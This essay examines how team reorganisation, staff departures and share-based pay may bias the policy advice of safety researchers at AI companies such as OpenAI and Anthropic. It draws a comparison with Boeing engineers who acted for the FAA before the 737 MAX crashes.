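The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, and The Next Web repeated this without first asking OpenAI for comment. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to the update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle cybersecurity, biological risks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In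 2025 OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams, so the change may have been smaller than the Financial Times report implied.

There are good arguments for dividing the work. Engineers may never read a central safety team's warning, whereas a biologist who sits with the people building a model can suggest a fix before the design is final. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, made this argument for the July merger, saying that safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. In early August OpenAI slowed the development of Astra because of its cybersecurity risks, so the company could still act on a warning after the reorganisation.

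A safety researcher in a research department reports to managers who also want to finish the model. If the researcher thinks a law should delay releases, those managers may have to approve the researcher's memo or meeting with a senator's aide. Dividing the work by subject also means that fewer people know about all of the model's risks. An official might hear from the cybersecurity lead that the model's hacking skills are manageable, and from the biology lead that its biology skills are too, while nobody is responsible for saying how the risks add up.

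### Who remains to give advice

Fortune's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. The estimate came from Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, and OpenAI's safety teams have since hired many people. But departures on this scale can change what a company's experts recommend even if nobody changes their mind.

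Suppose a team has 30 members, and half of them want a licensing law. Over a year, 10 of the supporters and four of the others resign. Five of the remaining 16 want licensing, so support has fallen from 50% to 31%. An official who asks the team for advice may conclude that experts have become less worried. This is how the selection account would work, but nobody has measured the opinions of those who left OpenAI and those who stayed.

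Not everyone leaves over safety, and some people's reasons are disputed. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". News broke the same week that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. As with the October dismissals, outsiders could not verify either side's explanation.

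Some advice also becomes available when staff leave. Brundage, Kokotajlo and William Saunders could criticise OpenAI more freely after they left, and Jade Leung took what she knew to the British government. Wang, by contrast, moved from government to OpenAI. But former employees' knowledge quickly goes out of date. Someone who left before OpenAI trained Astra can explain how the company used to make decisions, but not how well people can monitor that model.

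### How shares could bias advice

Many safety researchers receive part of their pay in shares or similar rights. A typical grant vests over about four years, meaning employees gain full ownership in stages and lose whatever has not vested if they leave. At a private company, staff usually can't sell vested shares until the company organises a sale or lists on a stock exchange.

Before 2024, OpenAI used these shares to restrict what former staff could say. Vox reported in May 2024 that, under the company's exit documents, people who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it could lose their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat may have kept some former employees silent for years.

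A strict law could also reduce the value of an employee's shares, but for most researchers that is a weaker reason to keep quiet than fear of dismissal. Suppose a researcher has a $4 million share grant, half of it vested, and a licensing bill would cut the company's value by 5%. She would lose $200,000 if the bill passed. If her advice raises the chance of passage by one percentage point, her expected loss from the lower share price is $2,000. If it also raises her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, her expected loss of unvested shares is $100,000, or 50 times as much.

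A founder with $4 billion in shares would lose $200 million under the same bill, and a one-percentage-point increase in its chance of passing would cost the founder $2 million on average. Shares therefore give the people who decide the company's position a much stronger reason to resist a costly law than they give the people who run the tests. If a law would protect the company from competitors, shares give both groups a reason to support it, and the founder has more to gain. Founders also rarely have to worry about being fired for backing a bill.

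Shares may bias researchers in a way that no such calculation measures. Someone with most of their savings in one company has a motive to believe that it is careful and that its products will do more good than harm. That person could sincerely give biased advice without thinking about the share price.

Stock-market listings would change these incentives. OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing in 2026, and Anthropic filed publicly in October. Fortune (2026) expected listings to make staff at both companies a lot of money. Employees have the most to lose from bad news just before a listing, because their shares are worth a lot but still hard to sell. The company also has a strong reason to look orderly. OpenAI replaced several senior executives in the summer of 2026 as it prepared to list, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), and Altman told staff to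 cut back on "side quests".

Staff can usually sell their shares about six months after their company goes public. A researcher who sells most of them and buys a broad index fund has much less reason to care how a law affects the company, and can afford to resign. However, a failed safety test might move a listed company's share price, so insider trading laws would give the company a legitimate reason to limit who hears about it. Staff would also gain some protection, because US law forbids listed companies to punish employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher could use that protection if the company misled investors about a danger, but not if it described the danger accurately and released the model anyway.

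A safety researcher who falls out with OpenAI may earn as much elsewhere, since Google and Meta have offered AI researchers large share packages that vest quickly, sometimes within months. This makes losing a job less costly, and people often argue from it that these researchers don't need their employer's money. But changing companies does much less to reduce a researcher's financial interest in how governments regulate AI, because a law that hurts OpenAI would probably hurt Google's AI business too. A researcher who moves to a government institute or a nonprofit escapes more of the conflict but usually takes a large pay cut.

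A stronger reply is that many staff have pledged to give away much of their wealth. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had promised to donate 80% of theirs. Someone who will give away most of their money gains little personal comfort from a higher share price, but they may still want one because they would have more to give. A donor who believes that an extra $10 million would save thousands of lives may care more about the share price than a colleague who would spend the money on themselves.

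Some researchers have acted against their financial interest. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, and OpenAI employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to groups that wanted stricter rules for their company. These cases show that owning shares doesn't determine what staff say, but they are weak evidence of how much shares influence people who never faced such a public choice.

### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

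Aviation offers some evidence of what happens when a regulator relies on a company's own experts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves new aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' engineers do some of the checks on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these engineers, and they reported directly to it. By the time Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the company chose them and they reported to its managers, with about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

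Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In September 2020 the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published a report on how Boeing designed the aircraft and how the FAA approved it. The staff obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted in November 2016 among its employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

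The survey did not show that any engineer had given in to the pressure and approved something unsafe. But the committee also found cases in which these employees kept important information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes activated unexpectedly, and a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond. He considered the result catastrophic. The committee said that four employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and that none of them told the agency.

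In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It required the FAA to approve each engineer a company selects to act on the FAA's behalf, and to assign its own advisers to work with these engineers. It also protected the engineers' right to communicate directly with the FAA, made it illegal for company supervisors to interfere with their work, and extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees.

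Safety researchers at AI companies are in a similar position because they know things about the product that the government cannot easily learn, and because the company that wants to sell it decides their pay and promotion. Companies can measure this kind of pressure, as Boeing did in its survey, but no frontier developer appears to have published a comparable survey of its safety staff.

AI safety researchers lack the legal authority that Boeing engineers had when acting for the FAA. Those engineers could refuse to approve a part, and the aircraft could not enter service without the FAA's certificate. An AI safety researcher can advise against a release, but the company doesn't need a US regulator's approval to go ahead. The Boeing engineers were also supposed to represent the FAA, so they were failing at their job if they hid a test result from the agency. A safety researcher at OpenAI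 represents only OpenAI, and may be breaking a confidentiality agreement by telling an official about a similar result.

Aviation also had detailed, well-tested standards, so an engineer could point to a rule that a part had failed to meet. AI safety researchers must often rely on judgement, which makes their objections easier to overrule and honest disagreement harder to tell from pressure. But researchers can probably change jobs more easily than most aircraft engineers could.

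The 2020 law did not completely remove the pressure either. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate. But the panel warned that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decided whom Boeing would furlough first.
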